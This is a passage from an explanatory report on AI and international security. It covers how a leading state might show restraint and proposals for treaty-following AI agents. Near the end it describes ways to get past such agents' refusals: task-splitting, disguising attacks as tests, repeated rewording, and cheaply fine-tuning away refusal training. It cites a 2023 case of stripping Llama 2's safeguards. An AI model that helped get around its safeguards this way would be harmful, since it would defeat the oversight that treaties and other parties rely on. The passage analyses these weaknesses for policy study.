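The model also leaves out partial victories and ambiguous behaviour, such as refusing one inspection. It treats the risk of catastrophe as fixed, although a state with a large lead could use some of that lead to slow down and work on safety. Aarne and Petrie think this matters little for the agreements that interest them most. But it matters a great deal for a dominant state, because the danger of racing, which is supposed to keep it in the agreement, shrinks as its lead grows.

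The 10% estimate of the risk is a rough judgement. It is based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The estimate is higher than 5% because it is meant to be the risk without any international coordination.

### Showing restraint in advance

The leading state could also try to convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if it had the power to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might show such restraint to lower the risk of a preventive attack. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily give any state such power, but rivals may fear that it will.

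There are two obstacles to binding the party that comes out stronger. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The state's intentions may also change, because new leaders take office and because power can change current leaders. These obstacles affect the possible measures differently.

| Measure | If the United States breaks its promise | Patell and Guest's assessment |
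|---|---|---|
| Public promises | It loses its reputation | Of some use, but probably too weak alone |
| Costs it pays whatever it does later | It loses nothing more | Poorly suited |
| Costs it recovers by showing restraint | It forfeits what it put up | Among the more promising signals, but largely untried |
| Making an attack impossible | It can't carry out the attack | Complete reassurance if it worked, but very hard to achieve |

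A state cannot show that it is peaceful by making a sacrifice in advance, because an aggressive state would make the same sacrifice. The aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war, since it plans to dominate everyone afterwards.

A deposit can work better. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government. The deposit must then be worth more than 100 to stop it from attacking. Even a deposit of 120 will fail if the government thinks it has an even chance of taking the chips back by force, because it then expects to lose only 60. And if AI makes dominance worth 1,000, no deposit that looks affordable today will be large enough.

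Other measures would need less new technology. The United States could write respect for sovereignty into the specifications for how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over secret weapons programmes and first strikes. Rivals would see a change in the law, but they might not see a secret order that ignored it. The law would also have to be worded to cover attacks by AI systems. One earlier bill would have required consultation before combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, but an AI attack might involve no service members and end sooner.

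Patell and Guest also describe more speculative devices. Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up most of the arsenal and stay locked even if their owner faked an attack. Automatic degradation would disable some of a state's important assets if it struck first. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. Britain, France and Germany triggered that mechanism in 2025, but against a much weaker state.

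Patell and Guest think credible restraint would be difficult to achieve in the hardest case, where rivals are sure that the United States will gain decisive power. It might take a combination of many policies and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful if rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80% chance that AI can bring decisive power, a 70% chance that the United States would be the one to gain it, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use that power against the rival. The combined risk is about 34%, which would lead the rival to attack if its threshold is 30%. If restraint measures lower the last estimate from 60% to 50%, the risk falls to 28% and the rival holds back. The measures may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

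The promise is narrow, though, because a state could keep it and still use its lead to dictate trade terms or settle territorial disputes in its own favour. In Fearon's account of 1914, German leaders feared this kind of peace from a stronger Russia. Restraint could reassure a government that fears destruction, but it would do much less for one that fears having to give way on everything else.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

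If AI agents do much of a government's work, they might hold it to its promises. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that follow their government's instructions but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. Such a treaty might forbid agents to attack another country's critical infrastructure or help with a coup. The proposal focuses on agents deployed by states and leaves private ones for later work.

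Each AI agent could interpret the treaty under the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which start from the usual meaning of the words in light of their context and the treaty's purpose. Alternatively, the treaty could set its own rules of interpretation and create a special body to settle disputes. If a treaty bans attacks on power grids, for example, an agent has to decide whether it may secretly map a grid's weak points. Agents trained in Washington and Beijing might reach different answers, each convenient for its own government. A special body could give one answer, but each government would still have to build that answer into its agents.

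*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a modest extension of existing international law that would make states legally responsible for what their AI agents do, without treating the agents as legal persons. This would make it clear which state to blame for a breach, but blame does little to deter a state that no longer depends on others.

An agent can also act only on what it observes or what its operators tell it. A government could split a forbidden operation into harmless-looking tasks, or describe an attack as a defensive test. Aarne and Petrie raise the same difficulty for chips, because finding a flaw in a computer system helps both to repair it and to break into it. Refusals are also not fully reliable. If an agent wrongly agrees to 1% of forbidden requests, and each rewording gives an independent chance, a government that tries 100 versions has a 63% chance that the agent will agree to at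 least one.

Retraining is a simpler way out. The government that deploys an agent would normally hold its weights, and Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the usual training that makes a model refuse requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to a large Llama 2 model for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. More advanced safeguards may take longer to remove, but a state leading the world in AI would have the best people to remove them. It could also use its existing agents to build new ones trained without any reference to the treaty.

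Other states would have trouble noticing, because they would need to know that the agents they inspected were the ones in use, that nobody had altered them since, and that no others were running in secret. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines tools that could help, such as cryptographic proof of which computation a secure chip has carried out, and signatures on the actions an agent takes through other software. It finds these tools more useful under an international agreement than within one country, because the parties could set up a shared authority to certify the results. But the tools can't reveal an agent running on an undeclared computer.

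Only parts of a treaty-following AI agent exist today. Developers already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes the laws of war. Neither kind of training gives a foreign government any assurance that a model will keep following such rules once its owner wants it to break them.

An agent's refusals would be harder to remove if the agent ran only on chips that rejected any model not signed by every party. The stronger state would then have to defeat the hardware before it could use a retrained agent, which might take years instead of days. But treaty-following agents would then depend on the same chip locks that Ansari estimates are five and a half to eight years away.
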